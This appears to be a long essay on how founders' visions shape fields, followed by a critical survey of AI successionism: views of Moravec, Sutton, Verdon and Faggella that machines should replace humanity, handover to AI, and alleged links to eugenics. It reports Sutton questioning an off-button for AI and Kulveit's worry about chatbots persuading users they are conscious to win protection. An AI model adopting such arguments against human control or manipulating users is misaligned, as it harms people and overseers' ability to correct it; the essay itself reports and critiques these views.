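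Weinberg lost his post in 1973. In his memoirs, he blamed his insistence on reactor safety and recalled a powerful congressman, Chet Holifield, telling him that if he was worried about safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. He had also promoted a molten-salt reactor while the AEC was committed to a different design, so safety was probably not the only reason. His removal still suggests that the field's leaders tolerated Strauss's extravagant promise more easily than a safety warning from someone who believed in nuclear energy.

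Polls give little support to the idea that the failed promise damaged public trust, though in 2003 the chairman of the industry's main lobby complained that the phrase "too cheap to meter" had "plagued" nuclear power since the early days. In 1975, more than twenty years after Strauss's speech, a Harris survey found that 63 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 19 per cent opposed it, although the promise had not come true. Support fell after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and clear majorities opposed new plants after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Support for building plants is not quite the same as trust, since someone can trust the engineers and still object to the cost. But the survey results fit Weinberg's concern about vigilance better than they fit a slow reaction to Strauss's broken promise.

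Reactor construction first stopped for economic reasons, not because of public opinion. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than American utilities had expected and reactors were becoming much more expensive, so the utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade. These problems began five years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Famous visions and forgotten ones

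The table compares the four fields by the ways a belief can act on a field.

| | Motive | Choice of problems | Content of methods | Money and posts | Public standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | Strong | Strong on human flight and NASA's plans | No sign | Weak: mostly military and Cold War money | Made space travel believable |
| Molecular biology | Weaver's, more than the scientists' | Some, through grants | Favoured physical tools | Strong | Little evidence |
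| Nanotechnology | Strong for Drexler | Weak after 2000 | No sign | Helped win money that others spent | Excitement, then fear |
| Nuclear power | Some | Weak | Weak: the navy mattered more | Weak | A lasting slogan; accidents mattered more |

Even this mixed record probably exaggerates the influence of visions, because these cases are well known partly for their visions. If half of a hundred new fields had visionary founders, and ten fields in each half succeeded, the visions would have made no difference to success. But a historian who studied only the ten successful fields with visionary founders might conclude that the visions had helped.

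A field's success can also make its early visionaries famous. Tsiolkovsky spent most of his life in poverty, and academic scientists ignored him. Hagemeister notes that he became a cult figure only in the age of space travel, with a monument in Moscow and a crater on the Moon. Spaceflight enthusiasts also wrote much of the field's history. Siddiqi (2006), in *American Space History*, shows that popular books by Ley and von Braun established the familiar story, in which the work of three lonely pioneers led to that of von Braun's team. Their version neglected other American rocket builders, including a group at Caltech, whose work mattered just as much.

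A founder's vision does not always steer a field. O'Neill's space colonies failed even though he had a professorship at Princeton, a detailed plan and an answer to the same fears about resources that inspired Drexler. Reason's *Premature Prophets* recounts how he presented the colonies as a source of solar power for an America anxious about oil, and how NASA paid for some studies. Then a senator known for attacking waste objected, and Ronald Reagan became president. By the end of the 1980s, most of the money and ideas in space were going into lasers for missile defence. Radar, by contrast, transformed war, aviation and weather forecasting without a founder who foretold a new stage of humanity. Engineers in several countries developed it in the 1930s to detect ships and aircraft.

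## What is successionism in AI, and who holds it?

Successionists believe that machines will inherit the world and that people should be glad of it. Some of AI's leading scientists have argued for this view in books, lectures and interviews. The journalist Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that successionists would hand the world over to AI even if humanity went extinct. Soviet engineers could build rockets without ever reading Tsiolkovsky's ideas about a species that would shed its bodies, but successionist ideas are harder to miss in AI.

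Successionism covers four separate claims. The first is a forecast that AI will take over humanity's leading role. The other three are judgements that this would not be bad, that it would be good, and that people should help it along.

Someone can accept the forecast and reject all three judgements, as do many researchers who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. Someone can also think that a world of wise machines would be better than ours but oppose building them because the attempt might produce cruel or mindless ones. Anyone who considers succession certain has to explain what helping it along would achieve, since help could change only when succession happens and what the successors are like.

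Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complains in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that supporters of successionism often switch between two claims. He says they defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then rely on the much stronger claim that whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it would be good.

### Replacement, transformation and handover

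The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two ways something else might take humanity's place. AI successionists want independent machines, built from scratch, to displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many others in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies and brains or copying their minds into computers. They want AI to obey people so that it can help them do this. Torres puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this second group because Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive.

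The investor Peter Thiel is a similar case. When an interviewer asked him whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for some time before saying yes. He then explained that he wanted technology to change people radically, so that they could change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), which reports the exchange, treats such hopes as a new form of eugenics.

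Torres describes both camps as "pro-extinctionist". Some people want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view, but Torres does not think this could last. Torres argues that posthumans would have no use for humans, who would still be consuming resources, so humans would soon die out. That forecast may be right, but it is not evidence of what supporters of enhancement want. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" but also carried risks. Someone can welcome that possibility without wanting everybody else to disappear.

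AI could also take charge without humans dying out, through a handover in which people let it decide the direction of civilisation. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) found that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard this as one of the better outcomes. Some accept it reluctantly. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that every plan he knows of for avoiding handover is at least as bad as handover itself, except not building superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person).

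Handover overlaps with successionism because in both, AI would replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. But people usually support handover because they expect a benevolent AI to look after people better than people can, whereas successionists value what the machines would become for its own sake. Someone can therefore support handover and still regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome.

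### From Moravec to the "worthy successor"

The best-known early statement of the view is *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec argued that humans depend on two kinds of inheritance, their genes and a growing body of culture, much of it stored in libraries and computers. People still have to maintain that culture, but he predicted that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it would pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would "find itself out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover. He predicted a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he refused to call it oblivion. He concluded that people should use their limited foresight to nudge evolution towards minds that could see further.

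Moravec also expected people to move their minds into machines. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) credits him and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised his work, with setting the main direction of this thinking. The paper compares these ideas to Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in which believers escape a corrupt existence and enter a glorious new one. The resemblance may help explain the ideas' appeal, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

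Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, was more interested in transforming people. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) began with the limits of the body. Better medicine had greatly raised the average life span, but hardly anyone lived past about 115. He thought the brain had limits too, since experiments suggested that people could not store more than about two bits of information a second for long. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would collect about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold.

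Minsky's solution was to replace worn-out organs, attach new devices to the brain and eventually replace every part of it. In doing so, he wrote, "we'll be making ourselves into machines". He saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, because he did not like to think in terms of "us" and "them". He borrowed Moravec's term "mind-children" for the resulting beings, and suggested that they might think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute would seem to them about as long as a year does to us.

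Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is the most eminent scientist now defending succession. He helped create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and in 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes a 2015 talk in which he asked his audience to suppose that everything failed and AI killed everyone. "Is it so bad", he asked, that humans were not the final form of intelligent life? In 2023 he said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession".

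In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons why he thinks succession is inevitable. First, nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can impose a common decision about AI. Second, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at human-level intelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

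The last step is the weakest, because intelligence does not always bring power. Scientists, for example, do not usually rule the countries they live in. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, raised a related objection after one of Sutton's talks. He thought that Sutton's view of technology as a kind of ecology conflicted with treating intelligence as a matter of dominance. Sutton also told Patel to expect succession either to AI or to "augmented humans", so his conclusion could hold even if independent machines replaced no one.

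Sutton has expressed different degrees of enthusiasm for succession. He told Patel that it could turn out well or badly and that any change should be voluntary. But at a lecture in Singapore he said creating superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. The abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development. It recommends embracing this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and it opposes centralised control based on fear.

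Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. In July 2022, writing as Beff Jezos, he published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a co-author called bayeslord. They started from the idea that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture more energy from its surroundings. They inferred that the universe favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, and proposed to follow this "will of the universe". They wrote that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* quotes a passage in which Verdon counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists" and says that intelligence will have to move to non-biological material to reach the stars. He attributed this view to only part of the movement,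 so the label "e/acc" does not by itself make someone a successionist.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research business, says humanity should aim to create a "worthy successor". Speaking in New York in 2025, he described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. In his view, humanity carries the flame now, but AI might carry it much further and have experiences that people cannot imagine. According to *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. His standard is stricter than Verdon's, because an AI that was merely powerful would not count as worthy.

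The table sets out where each of them stands on the four claims and what kind of successor he has in mind.

| | Will it happen? | Would it be acceptable? | Would it be good? | Should people help? | What would replace us? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by guiding evolution | Independent machines and uploaded minds |
| Minsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by improving bodies and brains | Mainly transformed people |
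| Sutton | Yes | Yes | Usually, though it could go badly | Yes | Machines or augmented people |
| Verdon | Physics favours it | Yes | Yes | Yes, as fast as possible | Non-biological minds |
| Faggella | Possibly | If the successor is worthy | If the successor is worthy | Yes, by making it worthy | Mainly independent machines |

Other statements are harder to classify. Elon Musk once quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether digital minds should take over. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to be calling for humanity's replacement. The comparison suggests that humanity's purpose is to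 start something greater, but Musk doesn't say in the post that people should die out afterwards, or that he wants them to.

### Machines as children

Moravec, Minsky and Sutton all compare intelligent machines to humanity's children. Every generation gives way to the next. In 150 years everyone now alive will probably be dead, and the people in charge may have values that would shock us. Few parents consider this a catastrophe, and most hope their children will surpass them. If we can accept successors who differ from us in beliefs and abilities, it is fair to ask why it should matter what they are made of.

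Sutton also compares AI to children to question human control of it. He asked David Price of the *Wall Street Journal* whether a parent would want a button to turn their child off whenever it did wrong. He told Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or see them as strangers and feel horrified.

Patel replied that kinship is not enough. Nazis were human too, but nobody who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be comfortable leaving it in charge. Good parents do not plan their children's careers in detail, but they teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, but pointed out that people still manage to educate their children well. The comparison with children then counts against Sutton's view, because it supports carefully shaping an AI's values before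 it becomes powerful. Parents also have an advantage over AI developers, because children are born with much the same emotional makeup as every generation before them.

Another objection concerns descent. In *Why I am not a successionist*, a blogger imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The blogger thinks the chimpanzees would have reason to object, even though they might have accepted evolving into humans. The example shows that a good successor may not be enough, but it combines two complaints. The llamas are not the chimpanzees' descendants, and they sterilised the chimpanzees without their consent. Parents love adopted children without any genetic tie, which suggests that the lack of consent is the more serious complaint.

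### The next step in cosmic evolution

Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now designing intelligent machines. He considers the last change profound because animals and plants can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People, too, have children without being able to explain how a child's intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could improve it deliberately, and their machines could then design better ones. On this view, people have no more reason to insist that evolution stop with humans than a fish would have to object to life on land.

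This account of the past is attractive, but it gives no reason to approve of what comes next. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both major changes. A Russian who was tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what would replace him. Verdon's appeal to physics has the same weakness. If the universe tends towards systems that capture more energy, such systems are likely, but that doesn't make them good. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* adds that if a formula for value gives its highest score to a uniform cloud of gas, we should doubt the formula.

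Samuel rejects the cosmic point of view. Value, she writes in Vox, is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the universe itself wants something. Sutton told Price that human extinction would be acceptable if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. But a universe without conscious beings has no interests, so no one could hold it back. Samuel's point does not settle the matter, because a conscious AI would also be someone. Its life would have value to it, and we would have to decide how to weigh that value against the value of our own lives.

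Landymore argues in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that supporters of the cosmic argument contradict themselves by treating humanity as expendable while giving it a vital role as the stepping stone to something greater. This objection is weaker, because a thing can be vital for a time and expendable afterwards, as scaffolding is. The harder question for successionists is whether people matter only as a means to something greater.

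### Moral worth without regard to species

Most people think it is wrong to ignore someone's suffering because of their race. Many also think it is wrong to ignore an animal's pain because it is not human. If a machine could suffer, enjoy things and make plans, it would seem arbitrary to ignore its interests because its mind ran on silicon. Faggella told the New York symposium that it would be a mistake to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" when people could ask larger questions.

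Successionists then reason that machines could have these capacities to a greater degree than humans do, and that there could be far more machines than humans. A world full of such machines could contain more happiness and understanding than ours ever will. They argue that we should let machines have the world if we want it to contain as much value as possible.

The case for giving machines moral consideration is strong, but it does not justify replacing people with them. If an AI's interests count as much as a person's, both have a claim to be treated well. A family with ten happy members has no right to evict a family with two, even if that would increase the total happiness in the house. To justify replacement, successionists have to treat people as containers for value that anyone may exchange for better ones. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce,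 accept something close to this, but most people do not.

Many critics also think it is acceptable for people to favour their own kind, much as parents favour their own children. This loyalty has limits. Racists have also claimed to be protecting their own kind, and loyalty to humanity would not justify torturing a conscious machine. But people can object to a proposal to get rid of them without thinking themselves superior to machines, or even caring more about humans.

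The argument also assumes that the machines would be conscious. Minsky was impatient with doubts about this and thought that philosophers who denied machines could feel were assuming "some magical spark" in human beings. He believed that human thought has many ingredients and that engineers could eventually supply all of them. He may be right, but he did not show that a machine with those abilities must also have experiences. This question is critical for Faggella because, if consciousness is what makes the flame precious, a brilliant successor without it would not keep the flame alive.

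Even a conscious successor might not be good. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, told Lovely that what Page and Sutton wanted amounted to "playing dice" with humanity. A successor that seized power by force would show that it lacked some of the moral qualities that were supposed to justify its succession.

### Who would have to agree?

Building humanity's successor would affect everybody, unlike having a child, which mostly affects one family. Torres estimates that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligent AI or any other digital posthuman to take over. This is a guess rather than a poll result, but nobody has asked most of these people for their permission. Teslo raises the same objection to handing control to AI, and wonders what democracy would mean afterwards.

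Sutton answers that most people have never had much influence over such things. They do not control nuclear weapons, and often feel they do not control their own governments. He thinks it "kind of aggressive" for anyone to insist that the future develop the way they want. He says people should concentrate on their own lives and families, which they can control.

But the same criticism applies to people who build a successor. They too are trying to steer the future, and others could not opt out. Sutton's remark that change should be voluntary is more promising, but it fits badly with his advice not to resist succession, since consent requires the freedom to refuse. Transformation is easier to reconcile with consent, because one person could upload their mind while their neighbour stayed as they were. Even then, the neighbour might be unable to compete for work or political influence with people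 who had made themselves a thousand times faster.

### A fallback if humanity is doomed

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make a more modest argument in *Human Extinction and AI*. They hold that humans have great intrinsic value, that their extinction would be terrible, and that people should try to prevent it. But runaway climate change or an incurable virus might one day make extinction unavoidable. If the threat developed slowly enough, they argue, people would have time to build humanoid robots that could carry on some of what humans valued.

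Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to imitate her seriously ill daughter. Each robot would observe a person and reproduce their knowledge, tastes, affections and behavior. The makers could leave out cruelty and other antisocial traits. There would not be enough robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to decide who was worth copying. They suggest giving an algorithm a large part in that decision.

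They admit that the robots would probably not be conscious and that much of the world's value would be lost, but they think some value would remain. The robots could behave morally, even making sacrifices for one another, and might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution until beings like humans existed again.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's article, the philosopher Alexandre Erler objects that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, including by making AI safe. He adds that a superintelligent AI that had turned against humanity might also interfere with the plan. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might be able to stop it, but Erler points out that any AI strong enough to protect the successors should also be able to protect the humans. He concedes that it would be irresponsible to make no plans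 at all for the worst case.

Erler's main doubt is about consciousness. On some theories of personal identity, people could survive as unconscious machines that kept their memories and aims. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if we became superb pianists. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. He doubts there would be much value in these systems making discoveries with nobody conscious to appreciate them. The proposal would be much stronger if the successors were conscious. If people could become those successors, humanity would end without anyone having died, which Erler calls a "benign" form of extinction.

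Even with conscious successors, the fallback does not justify hurrying to build them. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 5 per cent chance of extinction from causes unrelated to the project, and that successors would then preserve 30 per cent of humanity's value. Suppose also that building them adds a 2 per cent chance of extinction by a rogue AI that preserves nothing. If humanity's survival is worth 1, the expected value is 0.95 without the project and slightly lower with it, at 0.93 + (0.05 × 0.3) = 0.945. The fallback is worth building only if extinction is likely, the successors are valuable and the project is safe. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts a worthy AI successor on similar terms, if human extinction is almost inevitable.

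### How common is the view?

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, has heard successionist ideas from AI researchers at conferences, dinners and parties. Some told him that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He told Price that "the number of people who hold that belief is small", but that they are in positions of great influence.

Samuel considers the view more established than that. She concluded that it was "not a fringe view" after attending Faggella's invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, on condition that she would name only the keynote speakers. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Musk's company xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. A researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because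 AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would therefore live on.

Her report shows that the view has supporters inside important companies, but not how many, because people who accept an invitation to discuss a worthy successor are more likely than their colleagues to want one. Not everyone at the meeting wanted one. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Others were transhumanists, who hoped to keep some version of humanity going, and a biologist wanted people to merge with AI, although he expected only a select group to do so.

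After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo wrote that successionism did not seem popular there, although she had overheard people say that humanity could disappear if something better took its place. She found support for handover much more common. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. *Why I am not a successionist* expresses the belief that a large fraction of the same community would accept humanity's replacement by a good enough AI.

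These are all personal impressions, and they may differ partly because of their wording. Someone who would let a benevolent AI govern might support handover but still be appalled by extinction. A useful survey of AI researchers would need separate questions on whether they expect succession, would mind it, would welcome it and are trying to bring it about. The questions would also need to specify whether people survive.

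### Why the view may spread among people who build AI

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads partly because it is comforting. People find it unpleasant to hold conflicting beliefs, and they tend to adopt and repeat ideas that remove the conflict. Many people who develop AI know the arguments that it could escape human control or destroy humanity, but they are still making it more powerful and would like to think of themselves as good.

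Kulveit describes other sources of discomfort. Even if AI is safe, it may make human skill and achievement seem pointless, and extinction is frightening to think about. People also do not want to end up on the wrong side of history, and centuries of experience have taught them that technology usually improves life. According to Kulveit, an idea that relieved all this discomfort would let AI developers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism does so by treating humanity's replacement as progress.

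He argues that people can already form such an idea by combining a low opinion of humanity with a high opinion of AI and a belief that history moves in one direction. Chatbots may also help spread milder versions. A chatbot that persuades its users it is conscious, or that humans and AI are partners in cosmic evolution, may receive more of their attention and protection.

Kulveit regards successionism as a less common response to this discomfort. AI developers can also tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI before others do. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his explanation of why people hold it does not show that, because a comforting belief may still be true. A similar explanation could be given for people who expect AI to destroy humanity, since it can be flattering to know a terrible secret that most people have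 missed.

The history only partly fits Kulveit's explanation. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when robots were far too limited to threaten anyone, so guilt about dangerous machines can hardly have inspired it. Sutton gave Patel a simpler reason for his own view, saying that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and that this makes him open to change. Kulveit's account is more plausible as an explanation of why an old idea has found a new audience. He expects the discomfort to grow as very powerful AI comes closer, and to be strongest among people who work on it or know those who do. If he is right, successionism should be more common among people who build the most advanced models than among computer scientists in other fields, and most common among builders who take the dangers seriously.

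## Is successionism related to eugenics?

Kulveit looks for the causes of successionism in the minds of people who build AI today, while the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres look to history. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) asks why so many researchers see an obvious goal in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the values motivating much of this work are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

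TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Torres regards transhumanism as the backbone. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and extropianism was the first organised form of their movement. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself explosively, and modern cosmists hope to colonise and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

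Whether successionism descends from eugenics and whether it resembles eugenics are separate questions. Penrose's department of human genetics descended directly from a department of eugenics but rejected its aims. People can also arrive at similar beliefs independently.

### From Huxley to the transhumanists

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres divides eugenics into two waves. The first relied on selective breeding. The second began in the 1970s with genetic engineering, and its proponents later looked to nanotechnology and AI. Torres says first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism by asking why anyone who could perfect humanity should stop there.

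Julian Huxley is the clearest link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, in which he wrote that the human species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself". He had belonged to the Eugenics Society for decades and was its president from 1959 to 1962. Because he held both beliefs at once, his eugenics very probably influenced his transhumanism. In the essay he called for attention to the quality of people and not just their quantity, as eugenists did, although the policy he had in mind was to slow population growth. But he also described transhumanism as "man remaining man", whereas successionists want something else to take man's place.

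Huxley's influence on later transhumanists is harder to show. The modern movement began in the late 1980s and centred on the Extropy Institute, which Max More co-founded. Its members discussed freezing the dead, nanotechnology and uploading minds, and they did not need Huxley to arrive at these ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the movement in the 1990s, later named Huxley as a forerunner in a history of transhumanist thought. But people often find forerunners after they have formed their views, as Soviet space enthusiasts did with Tsiolkovsky. The shared word "transhumanism" and the later admiration for Huxley are therefore weak evidence that he shaped the modern movement's goals.

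The influence of transhumanism on AI is much better documented. Gebru told Truthdig that she found a "direct" link in the work of Ben Goertzel, who co-edited an early book on AGI in 2007 and wrote a cosmist manifesto. She says he wants AGI in order to create posthumans. Torres adds that Bostrom helped found longtermism and that his institute at Oxford shared offices with the main effective altruism organisation. These connections show that futurist groups have influenced one another since the 1990s, but not that any of them got its ideas from the Eugenics Society.

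The idea that machines will succeed humanity is older than the eugenics movement. In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a newspaper letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals and that people were creating their own successors. He hated the prospect and called for war against the machines. Galton's first essay on hereditary talent appeared two years later.

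In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that people should expect machines to take control, and he referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In the novel, a nation has destroyed its machines for fear that they would take over. Moravec took the phrase "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with clay crystals and only later came to depend on DNA. Butler and Galton had both read Darwin, so successionism and eugenics have a common source in his work, but neither had to come from the other.

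### General intelligence and the eugenists

Critics also see a link to eugenics in the idea of intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, says that the TESCREAL movements rely on first-wave eugenists' conceptions of IQ. Cave writes in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that the word "intelligence" became prominent in English only in the late nineteenth century, partly because of eugenic ideas.

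In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He explained this by a single general intelligence, or g, that contributes to every test. Suppose that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory have nothing in common except g. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their separate correlations with g. If vocabulary has a correlation of 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with memory, and arithmetic has one of 0.42 with memory, then vocabulary's correlation with g is

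√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8

The same reasoning gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for memory. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes a description of the positive correlations as "the most replicated finding in all of psychology". But the correlations do not prove that g is one thing in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on a different sample of many small, unrelated abilities.

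Eugenics influenced Spearman directly. He used Galton's correlation and said that reading Galton had prompted his experiments. In 1912 he and a colleague, Bernard Hart, imagined that people might one day need a minimum score to vote or have children.

Intelligence tests have a more mixed origin. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and defining words, to find children who needed special education. Galton had tried to measure ability by reaction times and sharpness of the senses, but Binet thought more complex tasks would work better. Goddard brought Binet's test to the United States and used it to identify the "feeble-minded". In 1916 Lewis Terman of Stanford published an expanded version, the Stanford–Binet, and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". He worried that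 people he considered inferior were having too many children.

During the First World War, Terman and other American psychologists tested about 1.75 million army recruits. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races in a 1923 book, and later admitted that his analysis was baseless. Eugenics strongly influenced how Americans used the tests and interpreted the scores, but Binet had designed the original test for another purpose. Cave, who recounts this history, adds that it does not discredit the whole science of mental testing.

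### From IQ to definitions of machine intelligence

The researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, animals and computers. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, including Binet's and Terman's, and concluded that it is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

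Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ is the intelligence of an agent π. For every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. The formula adds up the weighted rewards, so an agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones.

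Legg and Hutter took mostly vocabulary from psychology. Their mathematics came from computer science, and they rejected the IQ scale because it only compares a person with other people. Mental testing slightly influenced the content. In Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the next shape in a pattern, the right answer fits the simplest explanation, and Legg and Hutter connected this with their use of simplicity. Nothing in the formula refers to heredity.

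Legg and Hutter also quoted a statement by 52 academics, drafted by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. It first appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, in defence of *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about intelligence and class that also discussed race. In 2023 Microsoft researchers took a definition of intelligence from the same statement for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, their paper on GPT-4. Live Science's *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst* reports that only an earlier version of the paper cited the statement. On their podcast in December 2025, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender said that the reference disappeared after Bender objected publicly. They think that the statement's second page reproduced race science and that the researchers had not read it.

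Microsoft's researchers tested GPT-4 on problems in programming, mathematics and other subjects, and their results did not depend on the citation. They had borrowed some wording, apparently without checking where it came from.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows much more. It adopts the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of correlations between mental tests, using methods that Spearman pioneered. It adapts the theory's categories into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and scores AI systems on tasks modelled on tests for people. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

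Intelligence testing has clearly influenced the measurement of AI. Hanna and Bender point out that Raymond Cattell promoted eugenics and that John Carroll signed the 1994 statement. They argue that any scheme for adding up mental abilities and ranking minds by the total is "a eugenicist project". That is too broad, because a school exam does the same. Eugenicists also claimed that the differences were inherited and that people with low scores should have fewer children, and an AGI score implies neither. Hanna and Bender have a better objection, which doesn't depend on Cattell's views about eugenics. Psychologists developed the tests for people, and the same tests may measure something else in a machine.

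Having a way to measure AI is also no reason to want AI to replace anyone. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Sutton, who does welcome succession, told Patel that he took his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of AI.

### Replies to the TESCREAL thesis

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records the broadest version of the charge, that all concerns about alignment are fundamentally rooted in eugenics. Alignment is the effort to make AI pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Turing's 1951 warning counts against the charge, since he got the idea of machines taking control from Butler. The goal of general machine intelligence also came before most of the TESCREAL movements. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the 1955 proposal that gave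 AI its name, in which McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The proposal came two years before Huxley's essay and three decades before the Extropians. Bender still thinks the idea of human intelligence is "based on race science", but this ignores Binet.

The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He says that they spend page after page digging up connections with eugenics, racism and Christian prophecy, and that they quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had said that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but Gebru and Torres left out the end of his sentence, where he said that these needed urgent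 attention too.

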